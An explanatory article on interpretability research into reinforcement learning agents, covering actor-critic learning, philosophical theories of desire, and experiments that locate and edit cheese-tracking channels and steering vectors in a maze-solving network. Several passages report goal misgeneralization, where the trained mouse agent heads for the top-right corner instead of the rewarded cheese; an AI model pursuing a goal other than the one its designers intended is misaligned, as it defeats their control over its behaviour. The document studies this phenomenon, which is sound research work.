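# Interpretability Evidence of Goal and Value Representations Inside Policy Networks

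## Actors, critics and theories of desire

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives scores, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent, without being given the right answers. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. A trained game-playing network is a large set of numbers that turns a picture of the board or screen into a choice of move, and nobody writes a goal into those numbers. Interpretability research tries to find out what the network computes to make that choice. In several game-playing networks, researchers have found internal states that mark where a goal lies, hold a plan, or track how well things are going.

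Some of these states look a little like desires. But many agents consist of two trained parts, one that acts and one that predicts reward, and it is unclear which part a desire would belong to, or whether the word fits. That depends on how the two parts work together and on what a desire is.

### Reward, return and value

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything outside it that it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action; the environment changes and hands back a number, the reward. In machine learning the researcher designs the reward, for example 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 for anything else. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, so what counts is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones weighted less:

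r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step from now adds 0.81 to the return.

An agent acts according to its policy, a function that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its current policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Reward and value can easily differ. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of grinding beans to make coffee, which is not rewarding in itself but has a high expected value because it leads to the drink.

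In an actor-critic agent, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates value. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that the critic helps because rewards often arrive long after the actions that produced them, and a learner that responds only to immediate reward gets no feedback in the meantime. When an action leads to a state from which the critic predicts more reward than before, that increase can strengthen the action at once.

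### One update, step by step

For example, a mouse starts on the first square of a three-square corridor, with cheese on the third. At each step it can go left or right. Reaching the cheese yields a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step yields 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The critic starts with an estimate of 0 for every square. The policy stores a preference for each action on each square, all initially 0, and converts these preferences into probabilities with softmax, which for two actions gives "right" the probability 1/(1 + e^(left − right)). Equal preferences therefore give each action a probability of 50 percent.

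One update then runs as follows.

1. The policy draws an action, and the mouse moves from square s to square s′.
2. The environment returns the reward r.
3. The algorithm computes the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
4. The critic adds a fraction of δ to V(s), here one half.
5. The policy adds δ to its preference for the action it has just taken.

The formula in the third step compares two estimates of the same quantity. V(s) is the critic's prediction before the move, and r + γV(s′) is its prediction afterward, which includes the reward just received. If the critic's estimates were correct, the two would agree on average. A positive δ means the move turned out better than expected, and a negative δ means it turned out worse. Barto concedes that correcting one guess by another sounds like the blind leading the blind, but the later guess tends to be better because it includes some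 actual data.

Suppose the mouse happens to walk straight to the cheese in its first two episodes.

| Move | r | 0.9 × V(s′) | V(s) before | δ | V(s) after | Chance of "right" on s, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, first to second square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Episode 1, second square to cheese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Episode 2, first to second square | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 61% |
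| Episode 2, second square to cheese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 82% |

The third row matters most because the policy learns from a move that earns the mouse no reward. It can do so because the critic now assigns a positive value to the second square. If the mouse now went left from the first square, hit the wall and stayed put, the error would be 0.9 × 0.225 − 0.225 = −0.0225, and "left" would become slightly less likely. Over many successful episodes, the estimates approach 1 for the second square and 0.9 for the first, the errors shrink to zero, and learning stops.

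Present-day agents spread the same idea over large batches of experience. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the details for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. PPO combines prediction errors from several steps into an advantage A, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average. With ρ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the policy maximises the average of

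min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The clipping caps how far one round of training can push the policy: with ε = 0.2, the objective gives no further push once a good action has become 20 percent more likely than it was. The critic, meanwhile, minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the returns estimated from the batch.

In both the corridor and PPO, the critic's value estimate, V(s), is used only to compute the prediction error. Subtracting V(s) makes the policy's updates less noisy without changing their average direction, but the policy does not use V(s) to choose actions. In other designs, value estimates also influence which actions the agent takes. In the Brown University philosophy thesis *Can machines have desires?*, Tan describes an actor-critic agent whose critic predicts the reward of each available action and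 passes the predictions to the actor, which favours actions with higher predictions. Bista (2026) covers more designs in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Value-based methods such as deep Q-networks have no separate policy and choose actions using their estimates of Q(s,a). MuZero, a game-playing system, plans with a learned model and uses value estimates to evaluate the positions it reaches.

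### Trunk and heads

The mouse's critic and policy were two separate tables, but in a neural network the two often share most of their layers. For example, a network might process an image of a maze through a stack of layers, called the trunk, that reduces it to 256 numbers. Two small output layers, called heads, both take these numbers as input. The policy head computes four probabilities, for up, down, left and right, and the value head computes a single number, V(s).

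During training, both the policy's objective and the critic's error adjust the trunk, so it learns features that help either head. The 256 numbers can therefore include a feature that is useful only for predicting reward and has zero weight in the policy head.

The policy and critic can also have separate networks. Garcin and colleagues compared this arrangement with a shared network by measuring the mutual information between a network's internal features and various facts about the environment. Mutual information is roughly how much one can learn about one quantity by observing another. For PPO agents trained on Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, separation made the two parts specialise. Compared with the shared features, the critic's features carried 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in, while the actor's carried 20 percent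 less. Both carried more information about the value of the current state, with increases of 41 percent in the critic and 37 percent in the actor. A policy network without a value head can therefore still carry a good deal of information about value.

In principle, a policy trained for reward need not contain anything one could call a goal or a value, so finding out whether a particular policy does requires examining it. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed representation that still lets the policy act perfectly has only two states, "accept" and "reject". It leaves out how many parts remain and how much reward lies ahead, which a critic would need to represent.

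### Four ways of looking inside

An activation is a number that the network computes for a given input. In networks that process images, activations often come in grids called channels, one for each learned filter. Researchers have four main ways to find out what activations stand for and what they do. The example here will be a second mouse, at a T-junction with cheese in either the left or the right arm.

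To probe a network, a researcher records its activations on a large collection of inputs, labels each input with a fact such as whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe predicts well on inputs it has not seen, the activations contain the information. Probes are usually linear, which means they only add up weighted activations, because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. Good studies also run the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network, to see how much of its accuracy depends on what the network has learned.

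Ablation removes the information a channel carries by setting the channel to zero, or to its average over many inputs, so that the researcher can see how behaviour changes. If the mouse stops finding the cheese but still walks the corridors without trouble, the channel probably had something to do with cheese. If it bumps into walls, the ablation did more general damage.

Activation patching replaces activations instead of removing them. The researcher runs the network once with the cheese on the left and once with it on the right, then repeats the first run with selected activations copied in from the second. If the mouse now turns right, although the image still shows cheese on the left, those activations carried the information that decided the turn. In a variant called resampling, the replacement activations come from another input chosen at random, which destroys the specific information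 but keeps the values within their usual range.

To steer a network, a researcher records its activations in two runs, such as one with cheese and one without, and subtracts the second set from the first to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the network's activations in later runs, at a chosen strength, may make it behave as if there were more cheese, or less if the vector is subtracted.

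Unlike the other three methods, probing can show only that information is present, not that the network uses it. The input image contains both the position of the cheese and the colour of the walls, so a probe may decode both from the early layers even if wall colour never affects a move. The problem is worse in a network with both policy and value heads, because a probe on the shared trunk may pick up a feature that only the value head uses. To show that the policy uses a piece of information, one has to change the activations that carry it and find that the action probabilities change in the predicted way.

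A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome or a place and causally guides action towards it. A value representation stands for how good a state, an action or a plan is. In a set of lecture slides, De Font Reaulx also gives basic value a causal role, describing it as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. A number that merely correlates with expected reward would not meet that description.

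Interventions can mislead too. Setting a channel to zero may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the channel's normal function. If removing a channel changes nothing, another part of the network may be performing the same function. And an edit to a trunk shared by the actor and critic changes the critic's estimate along with the policy's choice.

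### Three theories of desire

A desire usually has several features. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, and is pleased when it arrives. Philosophers disagree about which feature is essential to desire and which are normal side effects. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, identifies three main answers in the naturalistic literature: action, pleasure and reward-based learning. Other theories equate desiring something with finding it good, or require enough of the usual features together.

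On the action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The disposition does not always lead to action, since a stronger desire or an obstacle, such as a shop being closed, may prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this as the most widely held theory.

According to the pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be true and displeasure when it seems not to be. On this view, desire commonly leads to action but doesn't require it, so a creature that could feel but never act could still have desires.

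Schroeder defends the reward-based theory, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The theory draws on neuroscience, particularly the brain's dopamine system, whose firing closely follows a prediction error like the one worked through above. It covers only intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake. Haas proposes a variant on which attributing either reward or expected value to something counts as desiring it, so wanting the beans ground as a means to coffee is also a desire.

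Here, a desire-like state is an internal state that plays at least one role essential to desire under one of these theories. Calling a state desire-like does not imply that it is a desire in the full sense or that the network feels anything.

### The policy-only view

People often describe reinforcement learning as if the agent worked for its reward the way a dog works for biscuits. Ringer, in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, objects that in the usual set-up the model never receives the reward at all. It acts; afterwards a separate procedure scores the actions and alters the model's parameters so that the high-scoring ones become more likely. Ringer compares this to breeding the dogs that sit and culling the rest, where no dog ever gets a biscuit. Any goal the trained model has is one that training happened to select, and it may differ from reward. (A designer can feed the reward to a network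 as an input, but the argument concerns systems that lack such an input.)

A similar argument applies to the critic. If the value head of a two-headed PPO-style network is deleted after training ends, the agent acts exactly as before, so whatever makes it head for the cheese must be in the policy head and the trunk. On the policy-only view, which generalises from cases like this, an agent's desire-like states are located in the trained policy alone, and the critic only helps to train it.

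The deletion test shows where behaviour comes from only in agents whose value estimates don't help choose the move. Under this test, the shared trunk counts as part of the policy, although the critic's errors helped shape it. The test also assumes that a desire is a state that produces action. On the reward-based theory, a desire is a state that drives learning, and in an actor-critic agent the signal that does this is the prediction error, which the critic helps compute.

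## Steering a maze-solving network by editing its activations

Deleting the value head can show that a mouse's attraction to cheese comes from the rest of the network, but not where it arises or what form it takes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for it directly in a trained maze-solving network. They found a small group of channels whose activations mark the position of the cheese, and redirected the mouse by changing those activations. To their knowledge, they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network.

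### The mazes and the network

The network came from an experiment on goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in several Procgen games. In the maze game, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. During training, the researchers always put the cheese in the top-right corner, so going to the corner earned the same reward as going to the cheese. When they later placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

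Langosco and colleagues also trained networks on mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere within a square region in the top-right corner, with a different region size for each network. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5×5 region. A mouse that walked to the corner and stopped would usually miss the cheese, so this network had to learn to respond to the cheese itself, at least in that part of the maze. By the end of training, it reached the cheese in nearly every episode. But when the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the same network sends the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the tendency to head for the corner persisted even though the cheese was often elsewhere in the region during training. The tendency faded only when the region became quite large.

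A long path to the cheese would not make these trips to the corner worthwhile. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, using a discount factor of 0.999. The reward of 10 for reaching cheese 50 steps away therefore has a discounted value of 10 × 0.999⁵⁰, or about 9.5. Since only the cheese gives reward, a policy that maximised return would go to it wherever it was.

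The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so it computes each move from only the current 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze. The image passes through 15 convolutional layers, grouped into three blocks, and then a fully connected layer that feeds a policy head and a value head. The policy head outputs probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. Each activation in a convolutional layer is computed from a small patch of the previous layer, so each channel roughly preserves the image's spatial layout, and a high activation at one point in a channel can mark a place in the maze.

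Mini and colleagues worked on a layer about halfway through the network, in the trunk that the policy and value heads share. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The team first tried to predict the mouse's choices from the maze layout alone. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a decision square, the point where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. They also dropped mazes with the cheese inside the 5×5 training region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be that accurate.

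To do better, the team used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, here the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. They started with eleven features, mostly distances between landmarks, measured either in a straight line or in steps along the corridors. Many of these overlapped so heavily that their weights were unreliable. Three kept the same sign in all of 2,000 random splits of the data:

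- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

With these three features, the regression predicted 82.4 percent of outcomes correctly and made a little over a third fewer errors than the baseline. All three weights were negative, so greater distance made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese.

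The distance from the cheese to the top-right square contributes most to the accuracy of the predictions. Removing it lowers accuracy to 75.9 percent, while removing either of the other two variables leaves it just under 82 percent. The mouse is therefore most likely to turn aside for cheese near where the cheese was placed in training. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two goals, the cheese and the corner, and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. This is a simplification, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither.

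Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese also helps predict the mouse's choice. The mouse has to walk through corridors, so only the number of steps should matter to it. To them, this suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of cheese. The evidence is thin. Including straight-line distance improves accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and they are more cautious about it than about the number of steps. They also ran the regression on thirteen of the maze networks, trained with regions from 3×3 to 15×15. The weight on straight-line distance was zero in three of the networks and positive in one, while the other two features had negative weights in all thirteen.

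### Eleven channels that track the cheese

If the network sometimes pursues cheese, some of its activations should carry the cheese's position to the later layers that choose the move. Grietzer found a clear candidate in channel 55, whose activations are positive (about 0.6) where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese in the image, the positive patch moved with it. The team checked all 128 channels this way and found eleven that track the cheese.

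To test whether these eleven channels affect the mouse's moves, the team resampled their activations. They ran the network on maze A but replaced the channels' activations with those from a run on maze B, which had different walls.

If the eleven channels influence the move only by carrying the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are. If the cheese is elsewhere in B, the mouse should act as if the cheese in A had moved there.

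In 200 mazes, the researchers checked whether the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square. It did in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in B, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The difference shows that the network uses the cheese position these channels carry. The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry something else, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

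Even a perfect set of cheese-tracking channels would not have produced a change in every case, because sometimes the old and new cheese positions lie down the same path or the mouse ignores the cheese. In most examples where the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse headed for the top right instead.

Another resampling test gave weaker results. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and ran the same test on eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

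| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the location of the cheese matters for the tracking channels and hardly at all for the others. But if the tracking channels carried only the position of the cheese, the 0.88 percent figure should be close to zero, and it is higher than the figure for randomly picked channels. Mini and colleagues concede that the results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour in general. They also point out that many tiny changes could produce the same average as a few large ones at important squares. The result at decision squares fits this explanation, since the cheese should matter most there.

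### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

After the resampling tests, which used replacement activations from real mazes, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 by hand. They left the other 32,767 activations unchanged and let the later layers compute the move. Since the channel's 16×16 grid covers a 25×25 game grid, each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide. The mouse often walked to the region that matched the edited activation instead of to the real cheese. In other cases it did not go there, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

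To measure how well this worked, the researchers used what they call the normalized path probability. These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path leads from the starting square to any other square. If the path takes t steps, and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the policy takes the correct action aᵢ on square sᵢ, the measure is

(π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. Suppose a target is four steps away and the policy gives the correct actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. Their product, 0.29, is the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target, and the fourth root of that product, 0.73, is the geometric mean. Taking the root makes near and distant targets comparable, because the product shrinks with every extra step even if the policy is equally reliable at each one.

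A path can score high on this measure even when the policy is likely to take a wrong turn at one fork. On a 20-step path, a policy might give the correct action a probability of 0.95 on nineteen squares and only 0.05 at one fork. The mouse would follow the path to the target without a wrong turn about 2 percent of the time, yet the path would score 0.82.

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes to reduce variance, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and averaged the scores. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised this to 0.695. These averages are not the fraction of attempts in which the mouse reached its target, and because the mazes contained no cheese, they don't show how well an edit steers the mouse when real cheese is present.

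Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers infer that the network contains other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. They may well be right, but the edits are also crude imitations of cheese. A value of 5.5 is about nine times what real cheese produces in channel 55, and real cheese changes a patch of activations across many channels. Some of the shortfall may come from giving later layers a pattern that did not occur in training.

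The mouse is easiest to redirect to squares on or near the path from its starting square to the top-right corner. Squares farther from that path are harder targets, partly because the unedited policy rarely goes there either. The ratio of the score with the edit to the score without it stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even for distant targets. The edit shifts the policy's existing tendencies without fully overriding them.

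### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also steered the network without choosing channels by hand. What they call the cheese vector is a steering vector made from two runs on the same maze, with and without cheese, both with the mouse on its starting square:

cheese vector = Activ(maze, cheese, start) − Activ(maze, no cheese, start).

Activ stands for all 32,768 activations at the chosen layer. On every later run in that maze, the researchers changed the activations to

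Activ′ = Activ + α × cheese vector,

where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it.

On the starting square, subtracting the vector gives the activations of a maze without cheese. On other squares, it may not remove the cheese's effect exactly. Suppose two activations at the start are (3, 1) with cheese and (1, 1) without, so the cheese vector is (2, 0). If the same two activations are (4, 2) on a later square with cheese, subtraction gives (2, 2), which may differ from what an empty maze would have produced there. Experiments were therefore needed to find out whether one fixed vector would work throughout a maze.

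Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so general damage doesn't explain the result. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave just as it did when the cheese was absent, though in a few its behaviour differed.

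A cheese vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. This is probably because the network's design lets information from one spot in the image reach only part of each channel by the middle layer. Cheese in the centre of the image can affect at most 100 of a channel's 256 activations, and cheese in a corner only about 25, so the vector largely changes one part of each channel.

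Adding the cheese vector has almost no effect. If the vector carried a general drive towards cheese, adding it should have strengthened that drive. The team proposes that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at that location, while adding it repeats information the network already has.

Turner, who supervised the project, describes the construction of another steering vector in a companion post. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the corridors there reach closer to the extreme corner. Turner therefore took a maze, opened a path to that corner, and ran the network on both versions with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese unchanged:

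top-right vector = Activ(maze with the path opened) − Activ(original maze).

Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to turn towards the top-right corner at decision squares. In some mazes where the mouse normally stops short of the corner, it now reached it. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and it was not proportional to the vector's strength. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one, but adding ten times the vector left most of the mouse's moves unchanged. At twenty times, the policy broke down and favoured moving down and left.

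Subtracting the top-right vector, however, did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and Turner had no explanation for this. The cheese vector therefore works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector only when added. If each vector controlled the strength of a goal, adding and subtracting it should both have an effect.

One possible explanation for both results is that each vector represents a feature at a particular place, such as cheese at one spot or an open path at another. The original maze contains the cheese, so subtracting the cheese vector would remove a feature that is already represented, while adding it would change little. The original maze lacks the open path, so adding the top-right vector would introduce a new feature, while subtracting it would change little. This may also explain why the mouse went to the middle of a large maze when Turner added a top-right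 vector taken from a very small one. Small mazes sit in the centre of the game grid with walls around them, so the top-right corner of a small maze lies near the middle of a large one. The idea remains a conjecture, and one observation counts against a strict version of it. In the network trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the one maze where Turner reports the result.

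When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had thought the two changes might interfere with each other, since the network was neither trained nor designed to handle them.

### How far the results extend

The most detailed findings, including the eleven channels and the path probabilities, come from one network, trained with a 5×5 cheese region. Turner tried the cheese vector on the other maze networks from Langosco and colleagues and found that subtracting it worked in all those that ever go out of their way for cheese, although the 2×2 network was a borderline case. The 1×1 network, trained with the cheese always in the same square, ignores cheese even without this edit. Turner checked these results by looking at the mouse's preferred moves in example mazes. All the networks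 also share the same architecture, game and training method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among different kinds of agent would be.

The researchers also had some freedom in what they reported. They tuned the strength of the channel edits by hand, at first on one maze, and later adjusted it to make redirection more successful. Turner chose the layer by subtracting the cheese vector at every available layer and picking the one with the most interesting effect. He had also tried and failed to find other steering vectors before the top-right vector worked. The large effects on behaviour, which the team measured across many mazes, hold up despite these choices, but they are little guide to how often such a search would succeed in another network.

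Some later researchers reused the mazes to study how training could prevent goal misgeneralization. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses cheese regions of size 1 to 10 and a reward signal that draws on a language model's preferences. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the game with simpler mazes of a fixed size. Both papers concern training, so they don't show whether the same channels would appear in newly trained networks.

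*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) applies steering to a different agent, a small network trained to walk across a grid from a start square to a goal by either of two routes. Training gives the agent no reason to prefer either route, and the experimenters try to add a preference afterwards by changing its activations. To apply existing contrast-based methods, they compare activations from successful walks along the desired route with activations from successful walks along the other. This contrast is much less clean than one between two maze images that differ only in a piece of cheese, because the agent also occupies different squares on each route. The comparison therefore mixes the choice of route with the agent's position. The paper presents the experiment as a test of the limits of existing steering methods, and proposes using a gradient update to fit the change to the desired behaviour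 instead.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up written as a final project for the ARENA training programme, examines the original network's last convolutional layer, well after the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. It finds many channels there that can be read as directions: go up, right, down or left. Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right 5×5 squares, but often leads to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. The middle layer marks the cheese's position wherever it is. These findings suggest that in mazes where the network sends the mouse to the corner, it often still has the cheese's position halfway through its computation, but the later layers fail to turn that position into a route.

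## Whether the maze network represents wanting the cheese or only where it is

The maze team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the original blog post asked why they didn't call it a belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, the agent's picture of the maze should change, but its wants should stay the same. If that is right, the edits change where the mouse believes the cheese is without changing its goals.

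One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for all the computation that draws the mouse to a region of the maze, which depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. A channel that marks the target is part of that computation, so editing the mark changes the motivation. On this view, a motivation must be made up of parts that are not themselves motivations, and one of those parts may only record a position.

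A commenter then accepted this but argued that the distinction still mattered in practice. Nobody could reliably predict how a more capable agent with complicated plans would act on a false belief, the commenter said, but editing whatever holds its values might still control it. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs would not give that kind of control.

### Why redirecting the mouse cannot decide it

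Suppose the cheese is in the left arm of a maze and an edit to the network sends the mouse into the right arm. The mouse would make the same moves whether it still seeks the cheese but the network now represents the cheese as being in the right arm, or the edit has given it a new goal of reaching the right arm.

What a person does after reaching a place can show whether they wanted to be there or were mistaken about what it contained. Someone who wrongly thinks the keys are in the kitchen will look around and leave, while someone who wants to be in the kitchen will stay. The maze experiments don't allow this test, because the network has no memory and the researchers apply the edit at every step, so the false mark stays in place however close the mouse gets.

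Making the mouse ignore the cheese is no more informative. As a simple model of the choice at a decision square, let b be how strongly the network registers the cheese, w how much registered cheese counts, and k the pull of the corner. The chance of taking the path to the cheese is then

1/(1 + e^(k − w × b)).

With w = 5, b = 1 and k = 3.5, the chance is 82 percent. It falls to 3 percent if b is set to 0, so that the network no longer registers the cheese, or if w is set to 0, so that the cheese no longer matters. The parameter values are invented, but the resulting chances are close to the medians the team measured before and after subtracting the cheese vector. The drop fits a mouse that can't detect the cheese and one that doesn't want it equally well.

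### What the cheese vector removes

The team proposes that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese at one spot, which is a claim about perception. The proposal explains why the vector transfers only between mazes with the cheese in nearly the same place, whereas a general drive towards cheese would not.

Subtracting the vector does not always have the same effect as removing the cheese, so Mini and colleagues describe hiding the cheese as an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. This mismatch is weak evidence that the vector partly represents wanting the cheese, because a vector computed on the starting square may not exactly cancel the cheese's effect on other squares.

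Another commenter pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the input pixels would trivially remove it from the picture. Subtraction should therefore work at every layer where the network is still decoding the image, and the layer where it stops working would mark where the network begins to plan its moves. However, it could also fail because the later activations depend too much on the mouse's position for one fixed vector to fit.

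All of this concerns the vector. Even if the vector only hides cheese, the rest of the network must still contain whatever makes visible cheese attractive.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar, earlier edit but describes it as changing what the agent sees rather than what it wants. The paper examines a network trained with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Like the maze network, it has no memory and receives a single 64×64 image at each step. In the third of its five convolutional layers, the researchers found combinations of channels that respond to particular kinds of object. They then edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent, in their words, blind to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

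They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed from each cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
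| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were well targeted. Enemies in the game can change direction, which may explain why collisions with enemies moving right also rose. The buzzsaw edit produced about two fifths as many buzzsaw failures as a fully blind agent would have (last row). By repeating the procedure, the researchers reached at most about 50 percent blindness without harming other abilities. They infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, much as the maze team inferred that it had missed some cheese-tracking circuits.

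The failure counts don't establish that the agent was blind to buzzsaws, because an agent that detected them but had stopped avoiding them would also run into them. The case for blindness is that the researchers intervened on features they had already identified as object detectors. The maze team also edited features that mark an object's position, about halfway through a network. By the same reasoning, the redirected mouse is better described as "misinformed about the cheese" than as "given a new goal".

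### The pull of the cheese and the pull of the corner

A representation of the cheese's location does not explain why the mouse sometimes leaves the cheese. In one maze from the team's original post, the mouse detours four squares to collect cheese on its way to the top right. In another, it does not detour two squares for cheese near the bottom-left corner.

Mini and colleagues also compare two mazes with the same straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the top-right square, but with a longer walk to the cheese in one. The mouse is far less likely to go for the cheese when the walk is longer. The network seems to combine the cheese's position with the layout of the corridors, which can lead the mouse to the top-right corner instead.

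Weaker perception of cheese far from the top right seems unlikely to explain the trade-off by itself, because the cheese-tracking channels in the middle layer mark the cheese throughout the maze. A convolutional layer also applies the same filters everywhere, so the early layers are unlikely to treat cheese differently depending on its position. In the simple model, b seems to stay roughly constant while the mouse's choice changes, which points to a difference in how later layers use the mark. That difference is not yet evidence of a weaker want, because the later layers may just be worse at finding routes to places where training never put the cheese.

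The mouse's habit of going to the top-right corner is harder to explain by beliefs alone. No object marks the corner, and the mouse goes there even when the maze has no cheese. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also describes a maze agent that consistently moved towards the top right when it had no explicit goal. The outer walls show where the top-right corner is, but they show the bottom-right corner just as clearly, and the mouse has no comparable habit of going there. Something in the network therefore makes the mouse favor the top-right corner.

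That something might be a fixed tendency in the weights, with no internal state that varies with the strength of the pull. Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network does have such a state, which tracks the priority of going to the top-right corner, and that adding the top-right vector raises this priority. Such a state would resemble a desire more than a mark on a map does. The evidence supports only half of the proposal, because subtracting the vector should lower the priority but did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. Adding the vector may also just give the later layers false information that a path to the corner is open.

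### From a position to a direction

The ARENA project on the network's last convolutional layer shows how the network has transformed information about the cheese's position by that point. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so the mouse must go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Across random mazes, high totals were also associated with the path to the cheese leading up. Channel 73 behaves the same way for "right".

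Another test covered mazes where the mouse stood on a decision square and channel 73's total was above 30. When the cheese was in its training region, the path to it led right in 98 percent of these mazes, and the mouse went right in 98 percent. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98 percent, but only 33 percent of the paths to the right led to the cheese. The rest led to the corner.

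To check that these channels influence behaviour, the author set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent. This one channel, out of many, therefore accounts for a fair part of the failure in these mazes, but the author chose the layout because going up is seldom useful there and a spurious push upwards would do the most harm.

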